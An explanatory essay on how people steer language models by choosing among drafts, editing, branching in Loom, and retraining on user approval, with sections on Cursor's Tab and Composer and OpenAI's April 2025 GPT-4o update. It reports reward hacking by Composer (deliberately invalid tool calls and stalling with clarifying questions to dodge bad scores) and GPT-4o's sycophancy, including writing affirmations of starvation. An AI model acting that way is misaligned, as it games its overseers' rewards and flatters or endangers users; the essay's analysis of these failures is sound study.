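# Steering a language model by choosing, editing and retraining on the edits

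## What a person can change: the text, the prompt or the model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on the prompt, which is the text it starts from, and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A person who wants different writing can work on the output, by picking the best of several drafts or rewriting one by hand. They can also change the prompt, for instance by adding a note about the style they like. Or someone can change the weights by training the model further on the drafts the person picked and the rewrites they made. These methods differ in how much effort they take, and even more in who else they affect.

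### How one prompt yields many candidates

The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. An early draw affects everything after it, so two runs on the same prompt can produce quite different texts, each called a candidate. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At low temperatures the most likely tokens are drawn more often, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

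Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different texts for the same prompt. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 from a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With that order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical.

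Users can't always set the temperature. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a request that sets it can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anyone who wants more varied candidates from such a model has to change the prompt.

### Base models and assistants

How much the candidates differ also depends on how far the developer has trained the model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads. A model at this stage is usually called a base model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). Given half a forum thread, it will continue the thread. If the input looks like a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", it can act as a rough assistant by writing the Assistant's lines. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model, meaning that they continue training and adjust the weights,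 until the Assistant's replies are reliably helpful.

Post-training makes a model's outputs less varied in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model, on 15 tasks. They estimated how many of the 16 were effectively distinct in meaning, on a scale from 1 (all the same) to 16 (all unrelated). The base model averaged about 3.4 and the finished assistants about 1.8. For short stories, the average fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The assistants' vocabulary was at least as varied as the base model's, so they were expressing the same content in different words.

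*The Alignment Tax* (2026) also reports a fall in variety for another model, Qwen3-14B. Ten answers to a question formed an average of 9.26 clusters for the base version and 3.58 for the assistant, and on 28.5% of questions all ten of the assistant's answers fell in one cluster. The experiment grouped answers by shared pairs of adjacent words, so it measured wording. Its result is in slight tension with the Olmo finding that wording stays varied, but the two studies used different models, tasks and temperatures, which may fully explain the difference. Either way, a person choosing among an assistant's drafts has fewer distinct options than drafts.

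This doesn't make base models the better choice, because a language model acting as judge preferred the Olmo assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes the same dilemma for Llama 3, where the base model writes varied but poor drafts and the assistant writes good but similar ones.

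### What one edited email leaves behind

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a short email and gets four candidates. They pick this one, which has 40 words:

> Here is the budget. Could you check the travel and printing figures before Thursday and let me know if anything looks wrong? I must submit the final version to the board on Friday.

They delete the six-word opening, change "reach out" to "tell me", and send it.

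The choice itself carries at most 2 bits of information, since log₂ 4 = 2. It reaches that ceiling only if all four candidates had an equal chance beforehand. If two of them were near-copies, or one was hopeless, the choice carries less. (Choosing again at every branch of a growing text adds up to more.)

The rewrite leaves an edit record: the prompt, the model's draft and the person's version, stored together. The usual way to put a number on it is edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns the draft *y* into the edited version *y′*:

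$$\Delta(y, y') = \min(\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions})$$

Here the distance is 0 + 6 + 2 = 8. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) counts it in the model's tokens. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) counts it in words and divides by the length of the draft, which gives 8/40 = 0.2. Counting punctuation marks as words gives 9/45, the same ratio. The ratio can exceed 1 if the person adds more text than the draft contained, so it isn't a percentage.

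Edit distance reflects the work an edit took fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how much the edit matters. Changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" adds 1 to the distance, while cutting a pleasantry adds 6. Edit distance also leaves out the reason for the edit. The person may have cut the pleasantry because they hate stock openings, or because they had already emailed this colleague three times that morning. Gao and colleagues call this unstated reason a latent preference and point out that it can depend on context, since the same person may want an informal tone for family and a formal one for colleagues. A system that learns from the edit has to guess the preference from one example.

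### Where the guidance ends up

If nobody does anything more, the guidance affects only that one email and its readers. The next request starts from the same kind of prompt and the same weights, so the model will probably write the pleasantry again. Undoing the change means retyping six words or going back to another candidate.

To make the preference last, the person can put it in the prompt. They might save an instruction such as "no opening pleasantries", or supply the edited email as an example, which the software then adds to later prompts. The guidance affects only the conversations that include that text. Gao and colleagues chose the prompt because fine-tuning a model for each of millions of users is expensive, can make the model worse at other tasks, and can void the assurance from safety tests on the original weights. A written preference avoids these problems, and the user can read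 and correct it.

Saved guidance is harder to delete completely in commercial products. According to OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's memory, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to an item without deleting its source. Deleting the whole memory summary leaves past chats in place. Other people may also be able to see saved guidance. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered Claude Enterprise organisations a beta feature for retrieving the instructions their members have saved.

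Fine-tuning puts the guidance in the weights, so it can affect every output, whatever the prompt and whoever the user. The reliable way to undo it is to restore a copy of the old weights, which also discards any changes worth keeping. A LoRA adapter is easier to remove. It is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed, so an engineer can detach it, or keep one adapter per user. Gao and colleagues accept that adapters cut the cost, but their worry about safety assurances still applies, because even a small adapter can change behaviour a great deal while it is attached.

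Guidance trained into a model's weights also depends on the company that hosts them. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, according to its deprecation schedule. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI deprecates the base model, according to a notice quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A person who keeps their preferences in a written paragraph can instead copy it to a new model in seconds.

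A preference that someone types for their own use can very slightly affect the weights that everybody shares. If a ChatGPT user has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, OpenAI may use their chats and saved memories to improve its models. In activation steering, an engineer alters the numbers a model computes while producing an output, without changing the prompt or the weights. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks this technique between prompting and training in effect and effort.

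### Training on the record

Misra and colleagues show that a single edit record can be used for several kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the edited email given the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as better. The edited email and the draft form one pair, because the person evidently preferred their own version. The person's original choice among four candidates gives three more, pairing the chosen candidate with each of the others. DPO makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one, measured against the model before fine-tuning, and it needs no separate model to score outputs.

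In reinforcement learning, the model writes drafts, each draft gets a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. With user edits, the obvious reward is negative edit distance, so a draft the person would leave alone scores best.

All these methods move the model away from its starting point, the reference model. KL divergence measures how far. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over outputs *y*,

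$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the old model opens 60% of its emails with a pleasantry and the new one 10%. For that feature alone, with the old model as *P*, the divergence is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.9), or about 1.08 bits. With the new model as *P*, it is about 0.79 bits, so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows which model was *P*. Trainers use the divergence to measure how far the new model has moved from the old one, and they limit that movement by adding a penalty that grows with the divergence.

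There is decent evidence that KL divergence can gauge how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. They tested each tuned model on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. The divergence between the original and tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the tuned model had forgotten elsewhere. A fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a toy image task. Models trained with SFT forgot more than those trained with reinforcement learning at the same level of new skill, as *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports.

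Forgetting seems to depend on how much the training text differs from what the model would write itself, rather than on SFT as such. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct answers were closest to what the original model already produced, and a model trained on those answers with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar case in full-sized models, using SFT demonstrations from a large Qwen3 model. A smaller Qwen3 model trained on them beat the reinforcement-learning versions on one hard science benchmark outside the training domain, while a Gemma model trained on the same demonstrations forgot far more broadly.

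That is mildly good news for learning from edits, because the model wrote 32 of the 34 words in the finished email. Training on a page that the person wrote from scratch would probably change the weights more. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments used a real person's edits.

### What else changed

Shenfeld and colleagues measured two things that anyone adapting a model to a person also has to check: whether the output comes closer to what the person wants, and what else changed. Falling edit distance is imperfect evidence that the output has improved for this person, because people also stop editing when they get tired. It doesn't measure other changes.

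Drift is any change in the model's behaviour outside what the person meant to change. Some of it happens within a single output. A model trained on the email above might drop the closing line or the reason for the deadline along with the pleasantry. A written instruction can also cause drift, as when a request for a "brief" text removes half the facts. To catch it, someone has to read the whole text, not only the part the person complained about.

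Drift across tasks is harder to spot because nobody checks the other tasks. Marks and colleagues discuss an extreme example, in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm humans. They explain this by predicting that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write the training text. If they are right, training on edits that remove courtesies could make the Assistant more efficient or colder, depending on which trait the edits suggest. A colder Assistant might answer a message about a bereavement differently, and testing it on emails about budgets would not reveal the change.

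Retraining on one person's edits can also cause drift across users. Even if the model learns exactly what that person wanted, and only for the right kind of email, a colleague who uses the same weights may have liked the pleasantry that the edits removed. Separate adapters or prompts for each user prevent this. If users share the retrained weights, somebody has to ask the colleague about the change.

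## Loom: choosing among branching continuations

Picking one draft from several gives a person little control, because one choice among four carries at most 2 bits of information. Loom is a writing interface in which the person makes such a choice repeatedly, often every paragraph. Reynolds and McDonell present it in *Multiversal views on language models* (2021) as a tool for writing fiction with GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020.

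### A tree of continuations

In Loom, the user types an opening, and the model writes several continuations of a chosen length. The user picks one and generates several continuations of it. Loom also keeps the continuations the user didn't pick, so the text forms a tree in which each node is a passage and each path from the root is one version of the story.

Suppose a story opens with a letter arriving at a lighthouse. In one continuation the keeper burns the letter, and in another he reads it aloud to his dog. The user continues the version with the dog for three paragraphs, finds it dull, and returns to the one where the keeper burns the letter. The paragraphs about the dog stay in the tree in case they are useful later.

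Loom has one view for reading the current path as ordinary text and another for looking at the tree. Users can only choose among continuations or write as much of the text as they like. Reynolds and McDonell also discuss adaptive branching, which creates branches where the text could plausibly go several ways instead of at fixed intervals. Only five people tested the beta version, so the paper offers limited evidence of how well Loom works.

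AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, kept a single history. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* explains that players could erase an output and rewind, but saw only their current branch. Showing every branch would have required generating many samples that nobody was likely to read. Loom avoids most of this unnecessary generation by producing continuations only where the user requests them.

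Loom came out of frustration with AI Dungeon. Its creator, a researcher who writes as Janus, tells the story in an appendix to the post *Cyborgism* (2023). Janus spent hours a day in the game in 2020 and found that a few retries usually produced something far better than GPT-3's first output. Each retry took about 15 seconds. Janus saved the alternatives in linked Google Docs, which soon became unmanageable, then in a diagramming app, and later moved to a web app that ran many AI Dungeon games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once. Loom replaced these tools when Janus got direct access to GPT-3.

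### Curation as a research method

*Cyborgism*, written mostly by Nicholas Kees, proposes using tools like Loom for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Base models lose track of what they are writing about, drift away from the facts and vary wildly in quality. Developers usually try to train these faults away, but the post argues that this is dangerous because it produces more capable autonomous agents. It proposes leaving the model as it is and having a person direct it by pruning branches. The variation in quality is even useful to someone who reads many candidates, because only the best one has to be good.

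In an appendix, Janus describes generating a batch of continuations, usually fewer than 5 but sometimes more than 100, picking one, and branching again within a paragraph or so. Janus types little, often half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages and its longest path had about 300, so any single path leaves out at least 97% of what the model wrote.

Janus used these trees to explore ways of framing alignment ideas, to draft posts from outlines, and to generate imaginary comment sections for the drafts. Janus said GPT-3 hadn't been "massively directly helpful" to the research. The main benefit was a better feel for how language models behave, which Janus credits for noticing early that models answer better when they write out their reasoning first.

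Kees and Janus acknowledge that the plan might not work, since much of the evidence is anecdotal, and that people could waste their time on useless tools. The plan could also speed up the development of the agents they fear. Records of how people steer a model are good material for automating the steering, and they admit that anyone who holds such records will be tempted to use them that way. They worry most that other AI developers will adopt the tools. To prevent that, they would keep tools private or even shut down the project.

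Most developers have taken a different approach. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, an introduction to Janus's collected posts, it was hard to write prompts that a base model would continue with something economically useful, such as working code. The major labs turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. Janus's research has since moved mostly to chat models as well.

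### How far choosing moves the text

Janus also used Loom to write *Prophecies*, a collection of quotations that starts with mostly real ones and gradually shifts to generated ones dated in the future. The finished text doesn't show how many continuations Janus rejected for each one kept, so it is hard to say how much of the result is Janus's doing.

Janus measures the user's contribution in bits of selection, at most log₂ *n* for each choice among *n* candidates. Ten choices, each among four candidates, give up to 20 bits. That is enough to pick out one path among 4¹⁰, or about a million, although the user reads only 40 continuations.

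This count overstates the effect on the text. Someone who picks at random also leaves a 20-bit record, but ends up with exactly the sort of text the model would have written without them. A better measure is the KL divergence of the selected texts (*P*) from the model's ordinary output (*Q*).

Suppose the person always picks by the same scoring rule. Give each text the model could write a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's output that scores lower. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* samples has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is therefore

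$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is exact if no two texts tie, and an upper limit if some do. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For *n* = 4 the limit is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, which is less than half the 2 bits in the record. A method that always produced a text from the top quarter of the model's output would provide the full 2 bits, but the best of four candidates falls in that quarter only 68% of the time.

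Ten rounds of choosing among four continuations can move the text by at most 6.4 nats. A person making a single choice would have to pick the best of about 1,600 complete drafts to move it that far, while a Loom user reads only 40 short continuations. This is the best argument for branching. Reading more candidates per round is less efficient. With sixteen, the limit is 1.84 nats a round, so four times the reading raises the limit to a little under three times what it was. Each further doubling of the candidates adds less than 0.7 nats a round.

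Even 20 bits is very little compared with what typing supplies. If the model gave a word a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next, typing that word supplies about 10 bits, so two such words match the record of all ten choices. This may be why Janus gets so much out of typing the occasional word. Because choosing supplies so few bits, nearly all the detail in a page written purely by choosing comes from the model, even if every choice was careful.

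### Text that choosing can't reach

Choosing among continuations works only if the model sometimes writes what the person wants, and it is slow if the model seldom does. If 1% of continuations are suitable, about 4% of batches of four will contain a suitable one, as will about 15% of batches of sixteen. The person would have to read 69 continuations for an even chance of finding one.

Branching gets around this when the rare text is a series of fairly likely steps. A story that needs ten turns in a row, each with a 1 in 4 chance, comes up about once in a million complete drafts. Someone who branches at every turn will find it after about 40 continuations on average, provided they recognise each good turn. But the first paragraph of a good story can look unpromising, and then the user will probably prune it.

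Branching doesn't help when a necessary step is very rare. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the example of post-trained models that refuse to write unrhymed poems. Someone who wants an unrhymed poem from such a model would probably do better to write the first few lines by hand than to read a hundred rhyming poems. Base models have gaps too. According to the preface to Janus's posts, GPT-4's base model was hard to keep in the role of a truly helpful assistant.

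Post-training also reduces how much each choice determines. Choosing among sixteen continuations would supply 4 bits about the story's content if all sixteen told distinct stories. It supplies roughly 2.8 bits with the base model and 1.4 with an assistant, estimated from the number of distinct stories that Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3's output. Janus avoids assistants in Loom partly because of this reduction.

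### Selecting against side effects

A person who picks a draft for its tone also accepts everything else in it. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues measured what else changes when a model rewrites a text on request in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2026). They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which makes each text a point in a four-dimensional space. A request such as "make this slightly more formal" is an arrow from the original text to a target point, and the steering error is the distance between that target and the model's rewrite.

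Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change along the arrow, divided by the size of that change. Side effects are movement at right angles to the arrow, divided by the total distance the text moved.

For example, suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and nothing else to change. The rewrite raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which isn't bad. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Someone who checked only the reading difficulty would think the rewrite had nearly succeeded.

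Real models behaved much like this. Chang and colleagues tried 2,048 requests, each for changes to three of the four qualities. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were nearly as bad as those of smaller models. Llama 3.3 70B, the best model in its family, had a median side-effect score of 0.718. When a request for harder text didn't mention formality, the model tended to make the text more formal. Its median steering error was 0.535 on requests that went against this tendency, such as harder but less formal, compared with 0.404 on requests that went along with it.

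Better prompts mostly reduced miscalibration, while side effects were the more important problem. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific instructions and dropping the warning not to change anything else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Some other prompts, including ones that kept the warning, reduced side effects a little, but side-effect scores stayed close to 1.

Selection worked better than prompting. Chang and colleagues sampled between 4 and 128 rewrites per request and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With only four samples, the 8B model's median side-effect score was 0.673, lower than any model's score with one sample. This is probably because the model could already produce rewrites with few side effects but rarely did, and the prompts didn't make them common enough, whereas selection could discard the others. Each doubling of the number of samples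 lowered the median steering error by at most 0.031, a slow gain consistent with the best-of-*n* formula.

A program made all these selections. It had the target's exact coordinates and checked all four qualities every time, so it penalised side effects as heavily as any other error. A person usually has only a vague target, and someone choosing for tone could easily miss that the vocabulary had become narrower. The experiment shows that better candidates exist, but not whether people would pick them.

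Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make good rewrites more common. They trained a LoRA adapter for the 8B model, with a reward that rose as the steering error fell. This part of the study covered only reading difficulty and formality, so its scores aren't comparable with the ones above. These are the averages over 1,024 requests on texts held out of training:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
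|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one sample | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

(The paper's text gives 0.121 as the side-effect score after training, but in its table of results that figure belongs to the best of 128.)

Training brought the rewrites much closer to the target but did not reduce side effects. The untrained model's side-effect score was low partly because it returned the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but makes none of the changes the user asked for. The trained model stopped copying. When Chang and colleagues rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, the side-effect score fell to 0.025, but average miscalibration rose to 1.463, much worse than before training.

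They also argue that training taught the model to control difficulty and formality separately, because side effects became almost equal for requests to move both qualities in the same direction (0.322) and in opposite directions (0.317). That seems too generous, since the gap closed mainly because side effects got worse for same-direction requests, rising from 0.216, while the score for opposite-direction requests barely changed from 0.330. The end of copying may account for some of that rise.

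### The cost of reading

A program can compare 128 rewrites, but a person would tire of reading that many. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) gave 24 graduate students nine versions of an email and asked them to pick the one closest to what they would send. The students had three minutes to choose, because people in a pilot had rarely needed more than two and a half, and then two minutes to edit their choice. All of them ended up with an email they were fairly willing to send.

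Nine emails were manageable, although choosing one of them supplies at most 3.2 bits of information. In a much harder second task, the students had to list differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. Some people in the pilot found this exhausting and wanted to give up after about eight minutes. When the responses were in a plain scrolling list, students forgot what they had concluded about one model by the time they reached the other.

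Gero and colleagues also built an interface that could lay the responses out in a grid and highlight similar sentences in the same colour. The students found more differences between the models with this interface than with the plain list. They also worked longer, 9.7 minutes on average against 8.8, which may explain part of the improvement. The interface made no measurable difference for the nine emails, and some students found the grid overwhelming.

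In separate case studies, people brought their own tasks. Several were reluctant to look at many responses until a researcher suggested it. One of them then found that her prompt failed once in 50 responses, which mattered because she wanted to build it into a web application. With only four responses, she would have had about an 8% chance of seeing a failure that rare. Another participant, who normally regenerated a response only a few times, realised that he could build a better one by combining sentences from many responses.

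## Cursor and ChatGPT: training on users' approval

A choice in Loom changes one text, but the code editor Cursor and OpenAI's ChatGPT have both used customers' choices to retrain their models, so one person's keystroke or thumbs-up slightly changes what everyone else gets. Users just accept or reject a suggestion, or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without saying why. Each choice carries at most 1 bit of information, and the companies make up for that by collecting many of them.

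### Cursor Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab is a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

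The code written so far isn't always enough to predict what the programmer will do next. In those cases the editor should show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train the Tab model itself to make no suggestion when it was likely to be wrong.

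Jain illustrates the reward with round numbers: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Showing nothing earns 0, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion only when *p* is above that threshold. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15.

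The same reasoning works for any threshold *t*, with rewards of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. At a threshold of 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. By choosing that threshold, Cursor judges how annoying interruptions are on behalf of all its users. A programmer who hates interruptions might prefer a threshold of 60%, which would need rewards of 0.4 and −0.6.

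Cursor's real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Size presumably matters because the simple version undervalues large suggestions. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time would get a reward of 0.70, while a 20-line function that they accept 30% of the time would get 0.05, even though the function saves far more typing.

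To turn these rewards into changes to the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none), *π* is the probability of that action, *θ* is the model's weights, *R* is the reward and *J* is the average reward. For each sampled action, the training software calculates the change to the weights that would make the action more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely in similar code, and rejected ones less likely. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it doesn't directly affect the weights, but it becomes more likely whenever rejected suggestions become less likely.

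The formula holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. After an update, the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version and watch how users respond to it. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Both figures are Cursor's own, and Jain doesn't give the underlying rates. Users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Withholding 21% of the old suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would have raised the accept rate by 27%, so nearly all of the gain could have come from showing fewer suggestions. Showing fewer helps anyone who finds them distracting, but the higher accept rate isn't good evidence that the suggestions themselves got better.

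### Composer: two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a task. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated Cursor sessions. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains Composer on interactions with real users.

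Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with it, and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if the tests show no serious regression. One cycle takes about five hours. More recently, Cursor has said it still ships an improved version several times a day.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users got the new model while others kept the old one. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response was 10.3% shorter. These improvements are small, and the figures are again Cursor's own, without margins of error.

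An edit that stays in the codebase is a better sign of satisfaction than a press of Tab, because the user has had time to run the code. It is still an imperfect sign, since code also stays when nobody rereads it.

Composer also learned during training two ways to avoid bad scores without doing the work. One involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to read files or run things in the terminal. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and never received a negative reward for them.

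This happened for much the same reason that Tab learned to stay silent. In a simple policy gradient, discarding an example has the same effect on the weights as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose success on a task earns 1 and failure earns −1. A model with a 20% chance of success then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 if it tries and 0 if it makes a broken call. Each failed attempt makes trying less likely, so broken calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. Cursor gave Tab the zero-reward option on purpose but gave it to Composer by accident. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

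In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply without intervention. Tab's reward doesn't have this flaw, because the model gives up an expected gain by staying silent whenever *p* is above 25%. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable. It hasn't said what the quirk was or exactly what it changed.

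### Do real users expose the exploits?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's reaction and the reward might contain a loophole. But they argue that exploits are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report.

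In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the training environment and the real one.

Cursor's two examples are weak evidence, though. The company caught the clarifying questions by watching the editing rate, which it could also have done in a simulation, and it doesn't say how it found the broken tool calls. Monitoring also worked in Composer 2's simulated training. The team noticed that the model had begun leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only its terminal tool, and added rewards to discourage such habits.

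Both exploits also arose because the reward didn't properly reflect users' reactions. Someone who got a pointless question instead of an edit was probably irritated, but that irritation didn't affect the reward enough to stop the model from asking such questions. Jackson and colleagues correctly write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but exploits occur when the reward fails to capture it.

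The claim is most plausible for failures that users notice and dislike, such as broken code, which they tend to notice when they run it. If users enjoy a faulty behaviour, they have no reason to report it, and training on their approval will produce more of it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had this problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one case, reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

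OpenAI trains its chat models first on examples of ideal responses and then with reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

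Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an invented example, someone describes a bad business plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on expected thumbs ratings from users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Reducing the weight of the other signals can therefore reward flattery even if nobody intends it.

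OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs reward is a likely but unproven contributor. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It also says users' saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, whereas the longer one says that the April update introduced it as an additional reward. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way, but neither post-mortem says so. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

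By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours and also removed the rest of the update.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

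The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had added a reward based on those ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it gives good advice. The testers' impressions were less precise, but the training hadn't optimised for them.

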